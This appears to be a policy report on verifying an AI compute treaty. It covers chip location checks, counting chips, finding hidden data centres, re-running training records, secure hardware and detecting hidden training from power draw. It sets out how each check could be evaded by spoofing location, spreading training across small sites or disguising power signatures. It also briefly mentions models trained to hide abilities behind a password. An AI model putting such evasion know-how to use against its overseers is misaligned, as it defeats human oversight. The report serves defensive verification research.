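A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the signal took at most five each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It will usually be much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. Such a reply to a landmark in Singapore would rule out the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away, but would not show whether the chip was in Singapore or Malaysia. More landmarks narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

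An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away. Making it seem closer is harder if the verifier calculates distance using the physical limit on signal speed. If the verifier uses typical internet speeds instead, an unusually fast connection can make the chip seem closer than it is, a weakness that Avellar and Grunewald mention. An owner could also copy the secret key to a machine near the landmark and have that machine answer in the chip's place.

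How serious these weaknesses are depends on who is cheating. Avellar and Grunewald assume the cheats are smugglers and expect the method to be ready within about a year. They put the cost at under a million dollars for the chip's software and between 2.5 and 12.5 million dollars a year for the landmarks. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing such a system, and a bill that a US House committee passed in March 2026 would require location checks on exported chips. Scher and Thiergart assume the cheat is a powerful state with billions of dollars to spend and the chip in its hands, which is the right assumption for a treaty between the United States and China. They doubt that today's chips can protect their keys against such an opponent, and they expect better chips to take at least two years. A separate tamper-proof processor fitted next to existing chips might be quicker, taking one to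 two years to develop and about another year to produce and install.

However secure the method is, a chip in a secret data centre can still stay silent. If it is in the register, inspectors will know from its silence that something is wrong, but they will still have to find the chip.

### The chips that are already out there

Tracking chips from the factory works only for new ones, but millions already exist and no international body recorded where they went. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines company accounts, analysts' figures and news reports. Koopmanschap and Barten used its data to put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could trace 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch had looked only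 for large data centres, and those it had identified held about three million chips, or 15 per cent of the total.

These figures go out of date quickly, but no more recent total seems to be public. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gave an earlier total in January, when the stock needed more than 10 gigawatts of power. Its total is in H100 equivalents, which measure computing power, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten refer to chips, so the difference between the two figures does not show how much the stock has grown.

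Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that, as of early 2026, the project had not tried to work out which countries the chips were in. The project mostly counts a chip when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches the chip on, and it leaves out unsold stock. It counts chips that a developer rents as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear. Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips in China separately.

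Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit seems too high in that a million stray chips are unlikely to all be in one place. But it could be too low if a government is cheating, because a well-known company might own the chips and hide them on its behalf. An error of just 1 per cent in a count of 20.2 million is about 200,000 chips, enough for two secret sites of 100,000 each. No estimate based on sales figures will be accurate enough to rule that out, so a treaty would have to start with full declarations and a physical count.

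Old chips also remain useful for a long time. At the replacement rate of the American supercomputing centre, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, after two years the same cluster could do work that would have needed 90,000 chips at the start.

Scher and Thiergart propose making chips easier to count by concentrating them in fewer places and countries, with stricter export controls if necessary. They argue that people elsewhere could still rent the computing power. But a government that had to rent would depend on the goodwill of the country hosting the chips, which many governments are trying to avoid. According to Epoch AI, around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate.

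### Searching for hidden sites

Nuclear inspectors learned from Iraq that checking declared sites is not enough. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it then began to draw on a much broader range of information about each country.

For AI, the most useful evidence that needs no permission comes from satellites. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so analysts look for the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this clue fades as a site shrinks:

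- 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) fit into a building of some 2,000 square metres. They need large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on such a small building. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower.
- 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.
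- 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

They conclude that analysts can detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and that detection is much less reliable below that size. The figure is based on one open analysis, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and none was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may well do better than one researcher with public images.

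Electricity records can also help reveal a hidden data centre, if utilities cooperate. AI data centres draw a large, steady load, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, most of which would be breaking no rules. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing work as AI training. The error rate matters because inspections are politically difficult. A method that wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 large electricity users would send inspectors to 100 innocent sites. Combining power monitoring with satellite images would shorten the list, since few innocent buildings will look suspicious in both.

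All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult and stress that the range is uncertain. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider underwater sites a comparatively unlikely way to hide compute, and find that they would be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance.

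### What a hidden site could train

Whether these limits are good enough depends on the rule being verified. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed delivered about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The table uses the same assumptions to show how long hidden sites of other sizes would take to reach the strict caps from the previous section.

| H100s at the hidden site | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
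|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 × 10^23 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^24 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Present detection methods are fairly well suited to detecting violations of a cap of 10^27 FLOP. A violator would need something like 100,000 chips running for most of a year, and a site that size is about the largest anyone thinks a state could hide. A cap of 10^25 is much less secure, because a site barely large enough for satellites to detect reliably could exceed it in a month. Just 1,000 chips could exceed a cap of 10^24 in a month, and satellite images offer little help in finding a site that small.

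The stricter the cap, the more a treaty has to rely on tracking chips. Three of the proposals would start oversight at clusters far too small for satellites to detect. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. Miotti's proposed level corresponds to roughly 100 H100s, and Aguirre's to roughly 1,000.

### Employees, whistleblowers and spies

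A secret data centre also needs people to build it, run it and repair it. Teague and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' reports on leading models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres.

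The more people know a secret, the more likely it is to get out. If 300 people know about a violation and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them will. With 30 people, the chance falls to 26 per cent. These figures are illustrative and assume that each person decides independently, but a government would choose people it trusts and watch them closely, and all of them would fear the same punishment.

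Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make whistleblowers more likely to expose false declarations. Workers can recognise a false declaration only if they know what their employer has declared, so they should be able to read some of the declarations in confidence. Verifiers should meet workers regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them unnoticed. Anonymity and financial rewards would help too. None of this requires new technology, so a whistleblower programme could start long before secure chips are ready. It would probably work better in a company with thousands of employees than in a small military project.

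Interviews can uncover information that employees intend to hide. Inspectors would ask many employees the same narrow questions and compare the answers, since people who have agreed to lie may struggle to give consistent answers. A reliable lie detector would make interviews much more effective, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing one because it could be abused.

States can spy on each other without consent, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But an agency that reveals its evidence may also reveal its source, and other states have little reason to accept an accusation they cannot check. Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on the rivalry between the United States and China, as each would want to expose the other's cheating. This seems reasonable as long as both want violations exposed,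 but a government might keep quiet to protect a source or a trade deal, and outside states would have no way of knowing.

### Training spread over many small sites

A violator might not need a large site. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run that uses 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Each centre would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Together they would have the computing power of a single site with 100,000 chips. Splitting up the work slows the exchange of data between chips. But even if this made the run 30 per cent more expensive, a determined state could afford it, and 90 days of computing would still yield about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, 24 times a cap of 10^25.

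Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, using its own very fast network. Researchers have also found ways for distant sites to exchange data less often during training, though mostly in small experiments. Scher and Thiergart expect these methods to work at large scale, at least for some developers. If they are right, a verifier that looks only for large data centres will miss the most likely kind of violation.

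Spreading the chips across small sites does not reduce the number needed. The state still has to obtain 100,000 chips without a register showing them as missing, so tracking works as well against 20 small sites as against one large one. But tracking does not help with chips missed by the count when the agreement began.

More sites also give inspectors more chances to find one. If each of the 20 had a 10 per cent chance of being found, and these chances were independent, the probability of finding at least one would be 88 per cent. At 2 per cent each, it would be 33 per cent. Finding one site might be enough to expose the rest, because inspectors could then trace its staff, suppliers and network connections to the others.

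Verifiers could also lower the size at which monitoring begins, as Scher and Thiergart think they may have to. That would bring many more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. At the extreme, a violator could try to train a model on thousands of consumer devices that no register of AI chips would cover. Baker and colleagues concede that this would undermine every method that depends on monitoring AI chips. Verifiers would then have to hope that one of the many people involved revealed it.

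## Can a declared training run be checked without handing over the model?

Once inspectors have found a data centre and counted its chips, they still have to establish what the chips did. Suppose the owner declares one training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could repeat the training with the developer's data and code and see whether they get the same model, but no developer would agree to this because it would give a rival the data, the code and the model.

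A neutral inspector could look at everything and report only whether the developer had kept to the rules. But Petrie, Aarne and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find an inspector whom all the major powers would trust (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). Researchers have therefore looked for procedures and machines that could do the job instead.

### Recording and re-running a training run

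*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, proposes a procedure that much later work draws on. The procedure relies on hashes, which are short strings that a computer calculates from files. Changing a single number in a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash or find a different file with the same hash. A developer who hands over a hash has therefore committed to the file without revealing it.

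The procedure has five steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, software built into each chip pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. The developer stores the copy, while the chip keeps its hash where the developer cannot alter it. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
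2. The developer keeps a record of the whole run. It contains the settings, the training data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. The Verifier receives only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer has to say which run each hash came from.
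4. The Verifier chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. If the record is true, starting from the earlier checkpoint and using the recorded data should lead to the later one.
5. The Verifier examines the confirmed record to see whether the run complied with the rule, for instance by adding up the compute or searching the data for forbidden material.

The weights on a chip at any moment result from all the training up to that point. A developer who declares a false training history has to invent one that leads to the same millions of weights.

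Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine. If there were ten million H100s in the world, examining about 77,000 chips a year would give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. They would need to examine 6,000 a year for a run of 10^26 FLOP or slightly more, but 2.4 million for a run the size of GPT-3's, at 3 × 10^23. These figures are for runs that reach at least twice the limit, since weights recorded before a run passes the limit do not show that the limit was broken.

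Shavit estimated that catching training runs of 10^25 FLOP would take 232 inspectors if the chips were three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips. If all of them were that fast, the inspectorate would need around 460 people, which still seems affordable.

### How many segments to re-run

Repeating an entire run would take as much computing as the original, so the Verifier repeats only a sample of the segments between checkpoints. The calculation is the same as for missing chips in a register. If 5 per cent of the segments are false, 60 random checks have a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent, of finding at least one.

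Suppose 10,000 H100s train a model for 90 days, and the developer divides the run into 10,000 segments. Repeating 60 of them, or 0.6 per cent of the work, would take 1,000 H100s about five days. But the developer would have to store 10,000 checkpoints, and Shavit notes that each may take up terabytes. Longer segments would save storage but make each check require more computation.

The 95 per cent figure assumes that the developer commits to the record before learning which segments the Verifier will choose, and that every false segment fails when the Verifier repeats it. If half of the false segments passed, the chance of finding at least one would fall to 78 per cent.

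The most important assumption is that at least 5 per cent of the segments are false. A developer who wanted to teach a model about pathogens might need only a little forbidden data. If that data affected ten segments out of 10,000, 60 checks would have a 6 per cent chance of finding any of them, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would require repeating about a quarter of the run. Sampling is therefore better for checking a limit on total compute than a ban on particular training data.

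A developer might also hide a lot of extra training between two checkpoints, so that only one segment was false. Random checks would probably miss that segment. But the weights would change more than usual in it, so the Verifier should also repeat the segments with the largest weight changes. The hashes on the chips would help too, because any taken during the extra training would not match anything in the declared run.

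### Could a developer forge the record?

Jia and colleagues, whose method Shavit adapted, originally proposed re-running segments of training so that a developer could prove it had trained a model that someone else claimed. A thief would have the finished weights but not their training history, whereas a state cheating on a treaty would have the true history to work from and might be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. Researchers have already forged records that pass the original test.

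Under a secure method, as Shavit describes it, the Verifier could check a record using at most J computing time, and no forgery could succeed using less than F. The smaller J is and the larger F is, the better. When Shavit wrote, nobody had proved that any method met this standard, and he left the problem to future research.

Two tricks are easier to block. A developer could claim that the weights on a chip were just the random numbers that training starts from, or could declare one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. A treaty could prevent both by requiring developers to produce the starting weights with a public random-number generator.

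The developer could also be required to commit to the data and their order before training. It could not then choose data to fit the weights a chip later records, because those weights would not exist yet. But this doesn't work when the model learns from its own attempts at a task, because those data are generated during training. This is a serious gap because developers now do much of their later training this way.

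The chips also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit concludes that some chips would have to be exempt from recording weights until someone solves this, and the method could not show what those chips had done.

### A cluster that both sides trust

The Verifier has to repeat the segments somewhere, and the developer will not send its data abroad. Shavit proposes doing this on a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads its data and weights, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes. It then repeats the chosen segments, checks the record against the treaty's rules and reports only whether everything passed.

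Scher and Thiergart call such a mutually trusted facility "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem. Afterwards, the developer would also want proof that the cluster had kept nothing. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from MIRI, suggests filling the machines' memory with random data and then querying them about it at short notice. A machine that answers every query correctly has no room left for anything else. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the disks.

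Even an honest developer's results will not match exactly. Chips round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations matters. If a chip keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Thousands of chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order, and the differences grow over many steps.

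The Verifier therefore has to accept a segment when the recomputed weights W′ are close enough to the recorded weights W:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

The left-hand side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is the largest distance allowed. If ε is too small, the Verifier will accuse honest developers. A large ε lets a cheat make small changes without failing the test.

Engineers could instead remove the differences. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that fixes the order of the additions and gets identical answers from different Nvidia chips running a language model. It is slower because it uses a more precise number format than AI developers normally need. Developers would resist a method that slowed down all their work, and Shavit thinks they would accept a 1 per cent slowdown much more readily than a 20 per cent one.

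### Signed statements from chips

The Verifier would have less to recompute if it could trust the chips' reports about themselves. Some chips can already sign such reports. Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100. At startup, the chip checks that its internal software carries a valid signature, and it can then sign a statement about the software it is running. It can also run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area where even the machine's owner cannot read the data or change the code. Cloud companies sell this protection as confidential computing.

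Under a treaty, these features could let a chip confirm that it had loaded a certain model or run a certain test, without disclosing the model or the test. Ansari adds that the H100 already contains counters that track its FLOP. But Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying the count.

Scale is a problem because frontier training needs thousands of chips to work as one. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, confidential computing was still typically unsuitable for large-scale training, or even for running the most powerful models. It also offers limited protection against an owner who attacks the chip physically. Researchers repeatedly found ways to break into Intel's older sealed environments. Shavit proposes inspecting a random sample of chips, since most physical attacks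 leave damage that would be very hard to hide.

### Adding secure hardware

Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which combines an AI chip with a second processor that handles everything going in and out. Both are in an enclosure that detects tampering. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements, so the key can't be used to sign false ones.

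Each device would produce detailed records about its own chip, and the devices would combine these into a single statement about the whole run. The Verifier might learn only that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, not the exact figure or the method. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, adds that the devices could confirm which tests the developer had run during training and how much reinforcement learning (training by reward) it had used. They could also enforce a rule by blocking forbidden work.

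Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the hardware is feasible, though early versions may be less secure and handle only simpler rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the hardware into new chips and adding it to existing ones. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. But Petrie and colleagues say a high standard of physical security could take several years, and Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much the second processor would slow the chip down.

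### Is the tested model the one in use?

A safety test is of little use if the developer then deploys a different model. The simplest safeguard is to take a hash of the weights during the test and have the chips that serve users sign a hash of the weights they load. If the two hashes match, the weights are the same. The code around the model needs to be checked the same way, because a developer could remove a filter that blocks dangerous requests without changing the weights.

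Even a minor improvement to the model changes its hash, so the parties would need to agree on which updates require a new test.

Recomputation is a way to check that doesn't rely on the chips' signatures. The developer logs requests and answers, and the Verifier has a random sample rerun with the tested weights. If the developer were using another model for 1 per cent of requests, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of those requests, provided the two models gave recognisably different answers. A developer that used the forbidden model for only a few dozen requests among millions would almost certainly escape detection.

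A third possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the data, that a computation took place as claimed. Producing one has usually taken many orders of magnitude longer than the computation, though the workshop's report says researchers have been narrowing the gap for two years.

Checking the training could also help detect models that hide a dangerous ability behind a password. The developer would have had to train the model to do this, so the training examples should appear in a truthful record of the run. Petrie and colleagues think flexHEGs could plausibly confirm that no such training happened, but that doing so without exposing private data would be very difficult.

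If developers routinely supplied verified records of their training runs, outsiders could compare those records with the models on the market. A public model with no matching record would point to an undeclared run. *International Security Applications* warns, however, that governments might continue an AI race in secret, and this comparison would miss a model they never released.

### What exists so far

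In April 2026, Ansari rated how ready these methods were. On her scale, a "near-term" method needs engineering but no fundamental research, and one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Currently deployable | Needs many inspectors and cannot be continuous |
| Signed statements using existing commercial features | Near-term | A state with the chip in its hands may defeat them |
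| Confidential computing secure enough for a treaty | Requires R&D | Frontier training uses too many chips at once |
| Re-running samples of a training run | Requires R&D | Nobody has proved that forgery is hard |
| FlexHEGs | Requires R&D | Tamper-proofing could take years |

In August, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* described a pilot recomputation system that the company was building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo hopes that such tools will eventually confirm that the model served to users is the one that passed its tests, or that training is following agreed code and data.

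A second company, Lucid Computing, is preparing a more demanding trial. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to confirm where the chips are, whether they are running the declared job and which model they have loaded. The institute's experts will spend 18 months trying to defeat it, without showing Lucid their plans in advance. The results will be public, including any failures.

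These pilots have targets, but neither company's account gives test results. Lucid says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites Amodo's review of the field, which found that nobody had yet tried to break recomputation systems.

Proving which model is running is the most advanced application. It uses existing methods and has commercial value, since companies want to know if an insider has altered a model. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties a model's answers to its weights. Another prototype, presented at the May workshop, overcame the problem of slightly different results. Both prototypes concern models already in use, whereas the workshop's report lists evidence about training as future research.

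### Trusting a rival's chips

Nearly all of these methods assume that both sides trust some piece of hardware, which is their greatest weakness in a treaty between the United States and China. Beijing might fear that chips from Nvidia, an American company, could leak secrets or obey hidden commands. Washington would have the same doubts about a statement signed by a Huawei chip. Shavit acknowledges that a chipmaker could help its own government disable the recording.

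Shavit proposes publishing the designs of the security components so that anyone could search them for flaws, as do Petrie and colleagues. This helps, but a factory can make something different from the published design. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding parts or altering the layout. The change would have been hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues list checking that a finished chip matches its design among the problems that still need research.

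According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He advises the field to largely stop looking for a powerful chip that both sides trust.

His alternative is for each side to bring its own machines. At least three small clusters, built from different parts, would stand inside the Prover's data centre, cut off from the outside. The Prover would trust one, the Verifier another and a third party the third. All three receive the same data and run the same computation, and an answer leaves the room only if their results match. A false result from the Prover's machines would not match the Verifier's, and the Prover sees exactly what goes out, so the Verifier's machines cannot slip secrets into the answer. Both sides would need to inspect only simple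 parts, such as the glass splitters that copy the signals in a fibre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies a similar principle to recording a data centre's traffic, and estimates that a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

Each side would still need chips fast enough to repeat AI training, and it may not be able to make them itself. Cankaya proposes letting an ordinary AI chip do the heavy computation under the control of a very simple device that the device's owner trusts. The device gives the chip the inputs but not the result the Prover claimed. Without that result to copy, a sabotaged chip can pass the check only by doing the calculation.

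This seems a better answer than publishing designs, because it would still work even if each side's suspicions about the other's chips were correct. But a malicious machine could leak one bit of information with each deliberate disagreement, so the parties would have to limit the number of disagreements. They would also have to guard the room, and a state could secretly rehearse an attack on a copy of the equipment. Cankaya presents the design as a draft and asks security experts to find its mistakes. The third cluster might give a state with no frontier developer of its own a real role in a treaty, if it could obtain machines that neither rival controlled.

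## Can undeclared work in a known data centre be detected?

Inspectors can check a declared training run by re-running samples of it, but even full verification of that run does not show what else the same chips did. To find undeclared work, inspectors need evidence covering everything the chips did, preferably from equipment outside the owner's control. Such equipment could measure the electricity the chips draw, copy the data passing between them, or record everything that enters and leaves the site. It could also limit connections to speeds too slow for large-scale training.

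### Does the declared work add up?

Compute accounting compares what a site could have done with what its owner says it did. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, run at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds:

10,000 × (0.4 × 10^15) × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

If the owner declares this much work, the account balances. But if inspectors can establish only that utilisation was between 35 and 45 per cent, the chips could have performed up to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP more than declared. That is above the strictest proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, so the owner could hide a forbidden run at one site within a month. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, hiding one this way would take almost eight months.

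Electricity offers a separate estimate, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how much it reveals. They describe a chip's power draw P as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is everything else, such as idle power and cooling. A meter shows only P, and the owner can change r. On an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, the most expensive operations took 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the cheapest 0.79. Most of the difference came from the number format, since short, coarse numbers need much less energy than long, precise ones.

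An owner can therefore do the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for other work. The study calculates β, the most hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out. β is a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format, and it can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. The last column of the table, which this report adds, applies these shares to 10,000 H100s over 30 days.

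| What the inspectors know | β | Possible hidden operations |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy used, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Also what the declared work costs in energy, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as a real language model did in tests | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
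| Also that the chip was never in its cold, idle state | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

These are cautious upper bounds. In trials, the researchers concealed work equal to up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The last column is only a rough guide, because the shares come from A100s and the study does not extend them to a whole facility.

Even under the most favourable conditions, a power reading could not rule out a breach of the 10^24 cap, and those conditions are hard to meet. Inspectors have no deployable way to observe a chip's clock speed without trusting the chip. If they don't know the clock speed, re-running the declared work lowers β only to about 1. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but the researchers left that for later work.

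### Recognising training from its power use

The pattern of power use may reveal more than the total. When many chips train a model together, they all compute, then use less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Serving many users at once produces no such shared rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers simulated a meter on the power supply of a data centre that had declared only inference. Their software uses a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy to follow the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. The meter needs only two readings a second.

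Three other studies used real chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chips' built-in sensors to measure power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured current with a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) used the same kind of probe in a different way.

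| Study | Hardware | Workloads | Training detected | False alarms | Attempts to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | Training in place of declared inference, with smaller jobs in the background | At least 96% of five-minute periods without disguise; 87% of day-long runs under the strongest disguise | 1% of five-minute periods; about 0.1% of day-long runs | Eight disguises, by an operator who knows the detector |
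| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at once | 1,404 runs of training, inference and other computing | 98.9% overall; for unfamiliar disguises, 92% on average and 43% at worst | 3.1% | 20 families of disguise, some aimed at the detector's weaknesses |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | At least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | About 3% of undisguised recordings misclassified, counting every kind of error | Four disguises |
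| Kimpson | One H200 | Training and inference with one small language model, plus non-AI tasks | At least 99.9% of five-second periods; all 188 hidden episodes in a continuous test | One in 8.8 hours of declared work | Five disguises, none adapted to the detector |

The built-in sensors cost nothing to read and reveal neither the model nor its data, but the owner's software reads them and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware prevents this. A verifier can avoid the problem by using its own probe or meter, but inspectors then need access to the building and have to protect their equipment from tampering.

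Disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. In the simulated data centre, the strongest disguise made the rhythm very irregular and hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the software still caught most of the runs by combining the 288 periods in a day. The disguise also made training less effective, so a small test model needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result. That would deter a company more than a state with spare chips, and nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

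The simulation is weaker evidence than the tests on real chips. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference themselves and did not check it against real traces. Some ordinary inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, may have a regular rhythm and cause false alarms. Data centres may also install equipment that smooths their power use to protect the grid. This could hide the rhythm of training from a meter outside, and the verifier would then have to place one closer to the chips.

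Real clusters may be easier to monitor than single chips in one respect, because the rhythmic signal from synchronised training grows in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out.

### Comparing a chip with its declaration

Most detectors learn what training looks like, so they may fail when an owner finds a new way to disguise it. Kimpson's detector learns only what permitted work looks like. Inspectors record the current while the chip does each kind of declared work, and the detector later flags anything different. This method suits a treaty well because the owner has to declare all work anyway.

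Kimpson recorded the electric current drawn by a chip for 23.4 hours as it ran a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. An alarm went off when three of five consecutive readings looked unfamiliar. It caught training that lasted as little as five seconds and was hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds of the start.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and performed declared inference for only 28 minutes. No alarm sounded in those 28 minutes, but a test that short cannot rule out a true rate of about six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day across 10,000 separately monitored chips, so a verifier would have to combine evidence from many chips before acting.

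An alarm also doesn't prove that training took place. The detector raised an alarm almost continuously while the chip did undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads inspectors to ask questions and may have an innocent explanation.

The method's main weakness is the original recording. If inspectors forget to record a permitted kind of work, the alarm sounds almost constantly while the chip does that work, which at least exposes the mistake. If the owner trains a model during the recording, the detector may later raise no alarm for hidden training. Nuclear warhead inspectors face a similar problem, because they must be sure that their reference warhead is genuine.

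Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to watch the recording and spread it over several days. When the reference came from a single session, the detector wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days. Inspectors should also test the detector with training that closely resembles the permitted work, since it may recognise obvious training but miss subtler kinds.

A detector that scores well in one laboratory may not do so in another. Kimpson tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's published detector on his own recordings from the same type of chip. One version labelled all the permitted prompt-reading (the stage when a model processes a user's request) as training. The other mislabelled little of it but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. A verifier would have to calibrate the equipment at each site, and again whenever the owner introduced a new service.

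Neither study that used a current probe included training by reward. During this training, a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving users. Because of that similarity, training by reward seems the most important workload to test next.

### Recording the traffic

Heavy data traffic between chips can also reveal large-scale training. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the internal network, where an outside observer cannot see it. A verifier would need to tap the links between chips, using devices that copy the signal in a cable. These taps could capture the numbers used in the calculations. They would also capture the developer's secrets, so they would presumably have to give the verifier only hashes of the data.

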